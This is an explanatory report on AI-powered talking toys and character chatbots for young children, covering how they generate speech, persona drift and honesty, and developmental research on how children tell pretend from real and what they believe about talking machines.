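# Coherent and honest AI characters for children who are still learning what fiction is

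## Who speaks when a toy or chatbot plays a character

An AI toy is a plush animal, doll or robot that can hold a conversation. A child speaks, software composes a reply, and a loudspeaker inside the toy plays it in a voice that suits the character. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) describes three popular ones: Grem, a plush alien; Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur; and Miko 3, a robot. On apps and websites such as Character.AI, users exchange messages with named characters on a screen.

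The software behind these products is a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. A character-wrapped model is a language model that a toy, app or website presents to the user as a named character. The child meets a rabbit or a robot, but a chain of separate programs, which several companies may have helped make, produces its sentences.

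### One question, from microphone to loudspeaker

Suppose a five-year-old squeezes the paw of a plush rabbit called Clover and asks whether it has a mummy. Clover is invented, but *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) documents each part of the software in a comparable research system. In that study, 76 children aged seven to nine used the system on school computers to design talking versions of their own toys.

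Speech recognition software first turns the child's voice into text, and it is less accurate for children than for adults. Martin Reddy, an engineer of talking toys, told Communications of the ACM that children have higher voices, stutter and repeat themselves, and that the speech software of the mid-2010s had been trained on adult speech. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) still lists faulty voice recognition among the failures of the three toys above. If the software mishears a question, the model answers the misheard version. If the model receives only the text, it gets no record of a giggle or a worried whisper.

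The software then places the child's words in a longer text. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions that the user normally never sees. Clover's might describe a shy rabbit who lives in a burrow and likes rhymes. In the system that Xiao and colleagues built, the system prompt held the toy's purpose, character, tone and rules. For each new message, the software added recent conversation, some classroom context and any relevant passages from uploaded documents. It showed the photograph of the toy on the child's screen but did not send it to the model. If a child asked such a model about the ribbon round the toy's neck, it would guess unless somebody had described the ribbon in words.

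This assembled text goes to the language model. Most commercial toys send their data over the internet to an AI company, which returns the reply, but Xiao and colleagues ran a small model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, on their own server. "Instruct" means that the developer has trained the model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. Nearly all widely used chat models are trained this way, which produces the default assistant, the helpful AI persona that the model adopts when nobody has set another. The answer about Clover's mummy therefore depends on both a paragraph about a rabbit and a long training that did not involve the rabbit. The paragraph probably does not mention a mother. Xiao and colleagues point out that the model may then fill in details that the designer never specified, and may fail to maintain details that the child expects to stay the same.

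A safety filter may check the reply before it reaches the child, and can let a sentence through, block it or replace it. Common Sense Media describes the child-safety layers in toys as late additions to models that learned from adult material, which leaves gaps. Filters can also weaken as a conversation goes on. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), this happened with two of the seven toys that the US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group, tested in late 2026.

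For a lesson on AI mistakes, teachers using Xiao and colleagues' system could switch on a second model that altered facts in some of the replies. For example, the first model could generate a sentence about a caterpillar eating three apples, and the second could change the number to five before the child read it. A lesson on checking facts followed directly. Still, two models had produced the altered sentence, and on the screen it looked like any other remark by the toy.

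Some of a toy's lines may not come from the language model, because a maker can store greetings, error messages and battery warnings in the device. *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged five and six, who adopted a plush AI toy, named it Gremmy and put it to bed beside their stuffed animals. When the battery ran out, the toy's voice said to find a charger, and the five-year-old began to search the house. The message didn't mention fetching an adult. It was most likely a stored warning, though the model could have generated it. The child had no way to tell whether it was a device notice or a request from Gremmy.

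The last component is the synthetic voice, which reads out whatever text it receives. Clover, a plush rabbit, might say that its mummy lives in the burrow, add that as an AI it has no family, and then ask for a charger. The first sentence follows the system prompt, the second comes from the default assistant, and the third comes from the manufacturer. An app could print its notices in a different colour, but a plush toy plays everything through one loudspeaker, so a five-year-old hears all three sentences as the rabbit talking.

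### When every line had an author

Talking toys are much older than language models. Mattel's Chatty Cathy doll, released in 1959, had 11 phrases. The most ambitious later talking toy was Hello Barbie, from 2015, which Mattel developed with the San Francisco company ToyTalk. (Xiao and colleagues gave their research system the same name.) KUNC's *Hello, Barbie! What Do You Want To Talk About Today?* (2015) put the number of the doll's recorded replies at about 8,000.

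Vlahos (2015), in *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child*, watched Barbie's writers at work. A child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke, and the recording travelled by Wi-Fi to ToyTalk's servers. Software turned it into text, looked for keywords and picked a line that an actor had recorded. The writers listed dozens of words a child might use to answer "how are you?", with one reply for "good" or "fine" and another for "bad". They expected nearly 200 answers to a question about favourite music. If nothing matched, the doll played an all-purpose line such as "Really? No way!" The writers flagged important answers, such as a child's favourite colour, so that Barbie could mention them weeks later. They also prepared for hard subjects, so a child who asked about God would hear that beliefs are personal.

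People wrote every line Hello Barbie spoke, so Mattel could read the whole script before any child heard it and correct it afterwards. Mattel had already made such a correction to Teen Talk Barbie in 1992, when it deleted the line "Math class is tough" from the doll's chip after the American Association of University Women protested. The maker of a toy that generates its speech cannot delete a line this way, because the sentence does not exist until a child's question prompts it, but it can rewrite the instructions, tighten the filter and test again. The advantage of generated speech is that the toy can talk about anything, whereas Hello Barbie soon had to fall back on all-purpose lines.

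The doll's fixed script kept her character consistent, but it didn't make what she said true. One ToyTalk writer told Vlahos that the team wanted to build "the perfect friend", and in a test session the doll asked a girl of about seven for advice on a quarrel with her friend Teresa. The doll stayed in character throughout, but the quarrel had never happened. Whether that counts as deceiving the girl depends on what she thought the doll was doing.

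### The vocabulary of slips and questions

Several terms are needed to describe what can go wrong between a child and a character. The examples all use Clover.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The identity, traits, history and manner of speech that the model is meant to keep up | Clover is a shy rabbit who lives in a burrow and likes rhymes. |
| Persona drift | A gradual change in behaviour away from the intended persona over a conversation | After twenty minutes the shy rabbit has become loud and bossy. |
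| Reversion | Drift in which an assigned character fades and the default assistant returns | The rhymes stop, and Clover offers five tips for better sleep. |
| Persona break | A single moment at which the output stops being the character's speech, by accident or by design | In the middle of a story comes the sentence "As an AI, I cannot eat carrots." |
| Reality status | Whether a thing is taken to exist in the world, in a story only, or in a game of pretence | The child counts the plush rabbit as real, a dragon as something from a book, and the tea in Clover's empty cup as pretend. |
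| Pretence | Acting or speaking as if something were so while knowing that it is not | A father drinks from Clover's empty cup and praises the tea. |
| Sincere question | A question whose asker wants the true answer about the world and not a move in a game | The child puts the cup down and asks whether Clover can really hear. |

Drift and reversion happen over time and result from how developers build and train models. A persona break can happen in a single sentence, and a maker may want one, for example when a child reports being hurt. Sincere questions are the hardest to spot. "Are you hungry?" can be an invitation to play or a real worry that the toy has had no supper, and the speech recognition transcript is the same for both.

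### How many children, and whose models

The surveys cover different ages and measure different things, and the data on the youngest children come only from parents. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) polled 1,004 American parents of children up to age eight and found that 49% had bought an AI toy or similar device or were considering it. Klein reports that 15% had already bought one and another 10% definitely planned to. These figures don't show how much the children talk to the toys.

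The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports an October 2026 Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, who answered for themselves. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot or companion, and about a quarter used AI at least weekly. The share who had ever used a chatbot or companion was 36% at age nine, 55% at eleven and 73% at thirteen.

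*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, distinguishes AI assistants, which companies market as tools for tasks (such as ChatGPT), from AI companions, which they market as friends or emotional support (such as Character.AI). Among 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 78% had used an assistant and 8% a companion. For ages 10 to 12, the figures were 64% and 6%. The companion figures understate how many children talk to a character, because an assistant can also play one on request. Of the children who had used either kind of tool, 12% had used it for role play. Among parents whose child had used a companion, 43% knew about it, compared with 85% for assistants. The sample came from a commercial online panel, and Herbert and colleagues warn that children may underreport companion use if they are hiding it from a parent.

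The models mostly come from companies that do not offer them to young children. OpenAI intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and up, Google sets a similar limit for its Gemini products, and Anthropic requires users to be adults. Developers who pay to build on the same models often face looser rules. In March 2026 PIRG reported that more than 20 toys sold online were advertised as running on OpenAI's models and five on Google's, although Google forbids its customers to build services aimed at under-18s. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten version of an NBC News story, describes how PIRG tested the rules. Its researchers signed up as developers with Google, OpenAI and xAI and met "no substantive vetting", while Anthropic asked whether they planned a product for minors. They then used the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic platforms to build a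 chatbot that played a children's teddy bear. OpenAI replied that its policies protecting minors apply to every developer and that it runs automated checks.

The evidence about which model a particular toy uses is weaker than the evidence that toymakers can get access to these models. Some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' systems, so their claims about what is inside a given rabbit are unreliable. But PIRG put such a model inside a rabbit itself, which showed that anyone can. So when Clover's persona slips, the child may hear an assistant that its developer meant for teenagers and adults.

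### Coherence and honesty

People can reasonably want a character like Clover to be both coherent and honest. It is coherent if it stays recognisably the same and does not contradict its own account of itself, and honest if it does not leave the child with false beliefs about the world, including about what Clover is.

Children seem to care about coherence. When Xiao and colleagues sorted 2,539 messages from children to their toys, they classed 1,541 as tests of some kind, and a third of these concerned who the toy was. Children who met a mismatch usually corrected the toy or tried again. The lessons encouraged testing, so the proportion of tests would probably be lower at home. The psychologist Tracy Gleason told Vlahos that imaginary companions often switch age, gender and interests, which is a reason not to overrate consistency. But the child chooses those changes, unlike changes in a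 model playing a character.

Coherence and honesty often require the same thing of a character. If a rabbit called Clover talks about having a mummy on Monday and says it is a computer program on Tuesday, the character is inconsistent and gives the child a confusing account of what it is. The two aims conflict when the child steps out of the game and sincerely asks whether Clover is alive. Saying yes would keep the character consistent but be false, while a true answer about computers may interrupt a pretend tea party and end the child's belief in the character.

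Parents also want things from AI toys that can conflict. In the Common Sense Media poll, 70% of parents said it was extremely or very important that an AI toy help their child learn, which requires true answers, and 22% wanted it to be a companion, which favours a toy that never breaks character.

Hello Barbie's writers could settle such cases one at a time. If a child told the doll about bullying at school, Barbie would stay in character and say that this was something to discuss with a grown-up. The maker of a generated character can put a general rule in the system prompt, but the model has to apply it to each new question, often without the tone of voice that would show whether the child is still playing.

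## How children learn to tell pretend from real

A child who asks Clover whether it has a mummy has to decide whether the answer is information or part of a game. Many adults assume that a young child cannot make that decision. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued in 1929 that children confuse fantasy with reality and do not firmly grasp the difference until about age twelve. A milder claim, still common, is that children under five cannot tell the two apart.

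Telling pretend from real involves several abilities that develop at different times. Most two-year-olds can pretend that an empty cup holds tea. Three-year-olds generally know that nobody else can see a dog they are only thinking about, but many are unsure whether knights exist. Belief in the Easter Bunny may be stronger at five than at three. The age at which children appear able to tell pretend from real also depends on whether a researcher asks them a question or watches what they do.

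### Pretending before the second birthday

Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, distinguished pretending from being mistaken. A man who jumps up from the table because he thinks he has seen a spider acts as if a spider were there, but he is not pretending, because he believes in the spider. An observer can easily misjudge whether someone is pretending. A toddler who lays out a toy tea set may be pretending, or may simply know where cups and saucers go. Leslie therefore counted play as pretence only if the child made one object stand for another (a shell for a cat), gave an object a property it lacked (treating a clean doll's face as dirty) or invented an object (a spoon that was not there). By this standard, most children start to pretend between 18 and 24 months.

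Leslie was puzzled that children start pretending so early, when they are still learning what cups and bananas are. If a child stored "this banana is a telephone" in the same way as "this banana is yellow", every game would damage her knowledge, and after enough games she would believe that a banana really was a telephone. Leslie called this problem representational abuse. He proposed that the mind keeps the pretend statement apart from ordinary knowledge, as if in quotation marks, and attaches it to whoever is pretending. In an example from Leslie (1994), a mother talks into a banana, and a two-year-old can work out that she is pretending, of this banana, that "it is a telephone". Because the false statement is kept in quotation marks, it doesn't change what the child knows about bananas.

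Psychologists disagree about how much toddlers understand of another person's mind when that person is pretending. Friedman and Leslie (2007) defended the view that children are born with a concept of pretending as a mental state, which they use both to play alone and to recognise play in others. On the rival view, young children think of pretending mainly as a way of behaving. Angeline Lillard found evidence for this in 1993 when she told preschoolers about Moe, a troll who hopped like a kangaroo but had never heard of kangaroos. Many of the children said that Moe was pretending to be one. A child can therefore join in a game competently and still have no firm idea of what the other player knows or intends.

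Adults give toddlers a good deal of help in telling pretend from real. Lillard and David Witherington (2004) compared how mothers of 18-month-olds behaved when they ate a snack and when they only pretended to. In this and similar studies, mothers who were pretending moved faster, made sound effects, exaggerated their smiles and varied the pitch of their voices. They also tended to catch the child's eye, perform the pretend act and then smile. Cues like these are called play signals. Japanese mothers make similar changes when they pretend, and British parents give toddlers of 16 to 24 months different cues for joking and for pretending.

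Lillard and Witherington argued that some of these signals help toddlers understand what their mothers are doing. That is plausible, but a mother who signals clearly may also play more often, so we cannot tell from observation alone how much the signals teach. A talking toy like Clover can reproduce the slurping noises and the sing-song voice, but it cannot smile at the end because its face is sewn.

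### Thoughts, rocks and sponges

Piaget also believed that young children mistake thoughts for physical things. Henry Wellman and David Estes (1986) tested this by describing, for example, a boy who had a biscuit and a boy who was only thinking about one, and asking which biscuit somebody could touch or other people could see. Even three-year-olds mostly answered sensibly, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls them "surprisingly good" at separating the mental from the physical. The finding is among the best supported in the field.

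Children have more trouble with objects that look like something else. John Flavell and colleagues (1983) showed preschoolers a sponge that looked like a rock, in what Moll and Tomasello (2011) call a pioneering study. After the children had handled the object and discovered what it was, the researchers asked them what it really was and what it looked like. Three-year-olds who now knew that it was a sponge tended to say that it looked like a sponge too, answering from what they knew rather than what they could see. Martarelli and Mast (2013) describe this error as a reality bias.

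Deák (2006), in *Do children really confuse appearance and reality?*, attributed much of children's difficulty to the test itself. People rarely ask a child two such similar questions about one object, and a three-year-old may not see that the second calls for a different answer. Moll and Tomasello gave three-year-olds an easier task with two objects, one deceptive and one ordinary. An adult asked for either the real thing or the one that only looked like it, and the children mostly handed over the right object. They did much worse when they had to match a single deceptive object both to what it looked like and to what it was. Three-year-olds seem to understand the difference but to have trouble applying both descriptions to the same thing at once. A talking rabbit also needs two descriptions, as a character in a game and as a product from a shop.

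### Alone with an imaginary monster

Harris and colleagues (1991) tested whether children can still tell pretend from real when what they imagine is frightening. They asked four- and six-year-olds to imagine either a rabbit or a monster inside an empty box. When asked, the children said that the creature was only pretend. But after the experimenter left the room, a number of them touched or opened the box, and some later admitted that they had wondered whether something was inside. A few four-year-olds who had imagined the monster did not want the experimenter to leave.

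The experiment can support opposite conclusions. Harris stressed what the children knew, writing in a passage on Playvolution HQ's *Trusting What You're Told* page that preschoolers who imagine a witch chasing them realise that what they imagine "is not real and cannot be observed by other people". But some of the same children behaved as though they were not quite sure, and both observations need explaining.

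To answer the question, the child only has to report what she believes on reflection, but when she is alone with the box she also has to consider what happens if she is wrong, and she can easily check by lifting the lid. She may also suspect the experimenter, since an adult who brings in boxes and talks about monsters could well have put something in one. And vividly imagining a monster can make her nervous whatever she believes, much as a horror film can lead an adult to check the back door. Woolley, whose review Martarelli and Mast cite, argued in 1997 that children and adults do not differ in kind in how they separate fantasy from reality, and the box experiment is compatible with that view.

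Children can also change their minds because of what they see. The psychologist Eugene Subbotsky told children about a magic table that turned toy animals into real ones. Most doubted it until he used a hidden magnet to make the animals move. Their new belief was false, but they had based it on evidence that an adult had faked.

The wording of a question can affect children's answers about what is real, even when they aren't frightened. Deena Skolnick and Paul Bloom (2006) asked whether young children understand that fiction contains many separate worlds, so that Batman could meet Robin but not SpongeBob. The children did separate the worlds, but they often said that Batman thinks Robin is make-believe. When the researchers asked instead whom a character could see, touch and talk to, the mistake largely disappeared. It probably came from the word "real". Robin is real to Batman but make-believe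 to the child, who has to work out which of the two the adult means. The question "Are you real?" is ambiguous in the same way when a child asks Clover.

### Friends who are not there

Imaginary companions seem like the obvious place to find children confusing pretend with real. Some children talk for months to an invisible friend, or to a doll they have given a name and opinions, and they may insist on a chair for it at supper. In the American sample that Sharon and Woolley interviewed for the study of doubtful beings described below, about 40% of the preschoolers reported having an imaginary companion.

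Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson (1993) found that children with imaginary companions were no worse than others at telling fantasy from reality. A few minutes of imagining a monster in a box can make a child wonder whether it is really there, but they found no sign that months of play with a companion did more to confuse children. Marjorie Taylor and Candice Mottweiler summarized the later consensus in the title of their 2008 article, *Imaginary Companions: Pretending They Are Real but Knowing They Are Not*.

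In one study, however, children with imaginary companions were more likely than others to entertain the possibility that a briefly shown image was a monster (Bouldin and Pratt, 2001). Many children without companions did so too, and Bouldin and Pratt suspected that some children are more credulous than others, whether or not they have imaginary companions. Children who spend a lot of time on fantasy may even be better at telling it from reality. In Sharon and Woolley's study, the children who pretended most sorted 54% of figures correctly into real and pretend, compared with 40% for the rest. The cause is uncertain. Practice may have taught these children the difference, or their games may have prompted their parents to explain it.

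### Knights, Santa Claus and the Candy Witch

Most of the support for the claim about under-fives comes from studies in which children sort beings into real and pretend. In *Do monsters dream?*, Sharon and Woolley (2004) made this task fairer by giving 61 children aged three to five a third tray, for figures they were not sure about. Earlier researchers had usually offered only two answers, so a child who didn't know had to guess and looked like a believer or a doubter. The percentages below are the shares of children who put each figure in the "real" tray. Random guessing would give about a third.

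| Figure | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary child | 50% | 71% | 82% |
| Dinosaur | 33% | 29% | 64% |
| Knight | 17% | 35% | 59% |
| Monster | 39% | 29% | 24% |
| Superman | 33% | 35% | 14% |
| Fairy | 50% | 41% | 52% |
| Santa Claus | 44% | 76% | 71% |
| Easter Bunny | 44% | 35% | 81% |

Only 46% of all the answers were correct, but this is not strong support for the common claim. The three-year-olds called an ordinary child real no more often than they called a fairy real, so their answers reflect the difficulty of the task more than belief in fairies. Children of all ages used the "not sure" tray, for 21% of figures overall. By age five, children were more accurate about monsters, knights and dinosaurs but less accurate about Santa and the Easter Bunny. Adults create evidence for these two by writing letters, hiding eggs and eating the biscuits left out overnight.

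Sharon and Woolley also asked twelve yes-or-no questions about each of six figures, such as whether it sleeps or has dinner with its family. Five-year-olds answered much as adults did and gave the real figures more human properties of every kind. Four-year-olds did so for physical and social properties but not reliably for biological or mental ones. Three-year-olds did not consistently distinguish the figures adults call real from those they call fantastical. When Sharon and Woolley grouped the figures by each child's own sorting instead, the children, including three-year-olds, gave more social properties to figures they had called real than to those they had called pretend (71% against 50% across all ages). So a five-year-old who puts Santa in the "real" tray doesn't think of him as an ordinary man. Sharon and Woolley suggested that such children have an in-between category, which later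 becomes the adult category of fantasy.

The sample was small, with about 20 children at each age, most of them from a childcare centre linked to a university. Other studies have found different levels of belief. In a 2008 study by Liat Sayfan and Kristin Lagattuta, nearly two thirds of three-year-olds said creatures such as monsters and witches exist, but 6% of five-year-olds did. Belief in monsters also fell with age in Sharon and Woolley's results, but no single percentage is a reliable rate of belief for a given age.

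To study how belief begins, Woolley, Boerger and Markman (2004) invented a being that children could not have heard of. Adults at a preschool told the children about the Candy Witch, who takes unwanted Halloween sweets and leaves a toy. Some families then arranged a visit, in which the child set out sweets in the evening and found a new toy in the morning. Most of the children believed in her. Among those who had a visit, belief was stronger in the older four-year-olds and five-year-olds than in the younger children. *Revisiting the Fantasy–Reality Distinction* (Woolley and Ghossainy, 2013) explains that the older children were better at reasoning from the toy to the witch, so their better reasoning led them to believe more.

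Later work on familiar figures also suggests that children learn what is real from adults. *The child's pantheon*, a 2020 article, reports how real 13 figures seemed to 176 children aged two to eleven. People the children knew of ranked highest, followed by Santa Claus, the Easter Bunny and the Tooth Fairy. Openly fictional characters such as SpongeBob came last, below ghosts and dragons. The article explains this ranking by arguing that a ritual acts as a kind of testimony, because a family that puts out biscuits for a visitor gives a child good reason to expect one.

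Yoo, Jiang and Rosengren (2025), in *Why Santa but not witches?*, asked parents why they encourage or discourage belief in figures such as Santa. They interviewed 39 American parents of three- to eight-year-olds in 2012 and surveyed 486 more in 2024. Parents encouraged belief to make childhood exciting and to pass on their culture, and discouraged it when a figure might frighten the child. According to earlier research that Yoo and colleagues summarise, children generally stop believing in Santa at seven or eight, though some parents go on encouraging the belief after that.

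### Children who doubt too much

Researchers have mostly studied how children mistake pretend things for real ones, as when they believe in Santa. Woolley and Ghossainy point out that children can also mistake real things for pretend. The knights and dinosaurs in Sharon and Woolley's study are among many examples.

Woolley and Cox (2007) read realistic, religious and fantastical storybooks to preschoolers and asked whether the characters were real. Across all three types, only about 30% of the three- to five-year-olds said yes. About 60% of the time, children also denied that someone like the main character could exist. Shtulman and Carey (2007) asked children about strange but possible events, such as a person drinking onion juice. Four-year-olds accepted these as possible 22% of the time, five-year-olds 50% and eight-year-olds 65%. In a later experiment, Woolley and Ghossainy gave four-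 and six-year-olds a photograph of each strange event, sometimes with an explanation of how it could happen, but the explanations made no difference.

Children have similar doubts about what they see on screens. Wright and colleagues (1994) found that five-year-olds tended to say that events in all sorts of programmes happened only on television, even though realistic actors leave out the winks and sound effects a mother uses to show she is pretending. The five-year-olds also could not tell whether the news was real. By seven, children better understood that some programmes are factual, but doubts can last much longer. A ten-year-old who had watched *March of the Penguins*, a documentary about emperor penguins, wanted to know why the filmmakers had used special effects.

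Woolley and Ghossainy trace these errors to young children overrating their own knowledge. One child in a 2011 study rejected the galah, an Australian cockatoo, saying, "I've never heard of them before; I doubt they exist." An adult in the same position is more likely to conclude that there are many birds she doesn't know. Cook and Sobel (2011) found that four- and six-year-olds were also less likely to call a machine real if it was unfamiliar, such as one that beeps when somebody enters a room.

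Tullos and Woolley (2009) gave children the names of six rare animals and asked for a first guess about whether each was real or pretend. Some children guessed "pretend" nearly every time, and others guessed "real" nearly every time. Among these children, four-year-olds tended to guess "pretend" and six-year-olds tended to guess "real". Many young children therefore don't believe everything they hear. This does not make children sceptics by nature, and Woolley and Ghossainy do not claim that children wrongly doubt more often than they wrongly believe.

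### How a child judges a newcomer

A child can rarely check whether an unfamiliar being exists, and has to rely on clues such as what it is associated with. Woolley and Van Reet (2006) told children about three invented things, sometimes saying that doctors used them and sometimes that dragons collected them. The children were more likely to think a thing was real if it was linked to doctors, and they became better at using this clue between the ages of three and five. Even so, they accepted an average of only 1.44 of the three as real. Without the scientific setting, they believed in the new things about as often as in monsters and fairies.

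Stories also give children clues about what is real. *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* describes an experiment in which three- to five-year-olds heard that sniffing a Popple Flower causes hiccups. They were more likely to expect real flowers to do this if the rest of the book was realistic. A child who learns facts from a talking rabbit has to make a similar judgement, because the rabbit may mix true statements about the moon with invented ones about its burrow.

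Children rely heavily on what other people tell them, which is all they have to go on for things like germs and oxygen. Harris and colleagues (2006) found that children believed in these and in unseen beings that adults around them vouched for, but were more doubtful about beings such as ghosts, which adults speak of less confidently. This influence does not always weaken with age. In the late 1920s, the anthropologist Margaret Mead found that adults in Manus, in what is now Papua New Guinea, lived by the wishes of ghosts, while boys often dismissed the guardian ghosts that adults had told them they each had. Vaden and Woolley (2011) found a similar pattern in American children who heard about events such as the parting of the Red Sea. Six-year-olds were more likely to accept the story if it mentioned God, while four-year-olds doubted it either way.

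Family belief can affect children's judgements beyond religion. Corriveau, Chen and Harris (2015) told five- and six-year-olds realistic, religious and magical stories and asked whether the main characters were real people. Nearly all the children said the characters in the realistic stories were real. Children who went to church or to a religious school said the same of characters in the religious stories, whereas secular children called them fictional. Secular children were also more likely to call the heroes of the magical stories fictional. The study compared existing families, so it cannot separate the effect of religious teaching from other differences between them. Religion can also discourage fantasy. Woolley told Life & Letters (2026), a University of Texas magazine, that some fundamentalist Christian groups do not encourage children to believe in Santa because they avoid suggesting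 that any all-knowing being exists other than God.

Children's feelings also affect what they judge to be real. Samuels and Taylor (1994) found that children who looked at frightening pictures tended to say that the events could not happen, even when they could. Carrick and Quas (2006) found the same for pictures that showed anger, but children tended to call the events in happy pictures real, even when they were fantastical. A frightened child may therefore say "It isn't real" to calm down, and children may be more inclined to believe that a cheerful character is real.

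Children must also notice that something is meant as a clue. Bering and Parker (2006) told some children that an invisible Princess Alice would give a sign if they chose the wrong one of two boxes. Then a picture fell to the floor, or the lights flickered. Children aged three to six behaved no differently from those who had not heard about the princess, and children did not take the hint until they were seven. A young child could likewise miss a subtle sign that a character is only pretending, though none of these studies tested that.

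### What children can do at each age

The ages in this table are rough, because most of the studies tested small groups of American preschoolers and children of the same age differ a lot. The claim that children under five cannot tell fantasy from reality is false for the abilities in the first two rows. It is closest to true for named beings whose existence a child cannot check, though children sometimes doubt too much there as well as believe too much.

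| Age | Well supported | Disputed or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 months | Most children begin to pretend. Mothers mark their own pretending with smiles, sounds and changes of pitch. | Whether toddlers understand pretending as a state of mind, and how much play signals teach them |
| 3 years | Children know that others cannot see or touch what they merely imagine. | Whether they fail the sponge test because they lack the idea or because the questions confuse them, and what their near-random sorting of named beings says about belief |
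| 4 years | Children recognise familiar people as real and keep different fictional worlds apart. They reject many unusual events that could happen. | How firmly they hold on to "it's only pretend" when frightened and alone |
| 5 years | Most call monsters and Superman pretend. Many believe in Santa Claus, and they give real figures more human properties than fantastical ones. | How many still believe in monsters (6% and 24% in two studies), and what they think of fairies and dragons |
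| 6 years | Children make more use of evidence and of what their community teaches. | How far a religious upbringing itself changes their judgement of magical stories |
| 7 to 8 years | Children better understand that some television is factual, and most stop believing in Santa Claus. | Why many still call strange but possible events impossible |

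## What children believe about machines that talk, and how far they trust them

A plush AI bear replies to what a child has just said, whereas a storybook bear has the same lines at every reading and an imaginary friend says only what the child makes up. The child pretends that the toy is a bear, but it really does respond. In the studies of monsters, knights and Santa Claus, children answered questions about beings they could not check on. An AI bear plainly exists, so the child has to work out which of the things it seems to do are real.

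Characters on children's television have long pretended to respond to their viewers. A character asks a question, pauses, and carries on as if it had heard the answer, whatever the children said. For *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters* (2020), Calvert, Putnam and colleagues built a version of the cartoon character Dora the Explorer that did respond to what children said. "She's talking to me!" one child exclaimed. In a sense the child was right, because a hidden researcher was choosing Dora's replies.

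A child who understands pretending can still misjudge a character such as a talking bear in two ways. She may think the bear only pretends to hear her, just as she pretends there is tea in an empty cup, and tell it things she would not want a company to receive. Or she may notice that it really does hear her and conclude that its feelings are real too.

### Four beliefs that can come apart

A child may believe that a talking toy is alive, that it has feelings, that it cares about her, or that what it says is true, and she can hold any of these beliefs without the others. Asking whether she thinks the toy is real is too blunt to distinguish them. People believe what they read in an encyclopedia without thinking it is alive, and a shop assistant has feelings but may not care about a particular customer. Unlike the other three beliefs, the belief that the toy tells the truth can be right about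 one sentence and wrong about the next.

Preschoolers already distinguish between some of the properties a machine might have. In a 2007 study by Jennifer Jipson and Susan Gelman, four- and five-year-olds rarely attributed biological properties to a robot dog, but they did credit it with perception and psychological abilities.

### Robovie goes into the closet

*Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known study of older children. Ninety American children, thirty each at ages 9, 12 and 15, spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a Japanese robot with a head, two arms and wheels. The robot shook hands, talked about the coral in an aquarium and played a guessing game. It asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one.

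Then a second experimenter interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. The robot objected that this was unfair because it had not finished its turn. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said that this hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark, and it kept pleading until the door closed. A 50-minute interview with the child followed.

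When asked whether the robot Robovie was a living being, 14% of the children said it was and 48% said it was not. The other 38% would not choose, and one of them called it "half living, half not". But 60% said that Robovie had feelings, so at least four in ten said it had feelings without calling it alive. The table shows the percentage of children at each age who gave each answer.

| Answer about Robovie | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
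|---|---|---|---|
| It is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% |
| It has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| It can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I might go to it for comfort if I were sad | 53% | 60% | 52% |
| I could trust it with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| It was not all right to put it in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |

The children's moral views were also mixed. While 54% objected to putting Robovie in the closet, 98% would have objected if it had been a person, and none objected to putting a broom there. Few thought it wrong to own the robot (14%) or sell it (11%). The 15-year-olds were more sceptical than the younger children on most questions, though many still thought the robot had feelings. Kahn and colleagues did not interview adults, so the study cannot show whether people grow out of this belief.

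People were secretly operating the robot in the experiment, because no robot of the time could have kept up such a conversation alone. When the interviewer mentioned another child who thought people were controlling it, 81% of the children disagreed. They credited the robot with a conversation that a person was steering. Language models can now keep up such a conversation without help, which makes the experiment more relevant to AI toys than it was in 2012, although most of these toys can't walk a child round an aquarium as the robot did.

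Robovie had also just told the children that its feelings were hurt. The study had no comparison group that met a robot without such claims, so the 60% describes children who have heard a machine say that it is hurt and frightened. Toy makers largely decide whether their toys make such claims.

### Were the children only playing along?

The psychologist Herbert Clark argued in 2008 that people treat robots much as they treat characters in a play, getting involved without confusing the character with a person. On this view, a child who says that the robot Robovie is sad is only playing along.

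Kahn and colleagues thought this unlikely. The children had kept to their answers through a long interview that sometimes challenged them, and their behaviour towards the robot fitted what they said. The researchers also cited a 2010 dissertation by Rachel Severson, a member of their team, that tested the idea directly. Severson questioned seven- and ten-year-olds about Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and about other things, including a stuffed dog. Whenever a child said one of them could feel a touch, for example, she asked whether the child had to pretend it could. Children said they were pretending about the stuffed dog but not about Pleo.

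This is good evidence that children see a responsive machine as different from a stuffed animal, but weaker evidence that they believe it has an inner life. A robot with touch sensors does register a touch, so a child could truthfully deny pretending and still have no view on whether the robot has sensations. Any question about whether an AI toy "hears" or "knows" something is ambiguous in the same way.

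### Does it care about me?

This belief has the least evidence, because researchers have mostly asked about related questions. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI* (2026), cite a 2021 study of six- to ten-year-olds and voice assistants, such as those in smart speakers. Of these children, 46% believed that an assistant could think, 65% that it could be a friend, 41% that they could trust it with a secret, and 48% that it would be good company when they were lonely.

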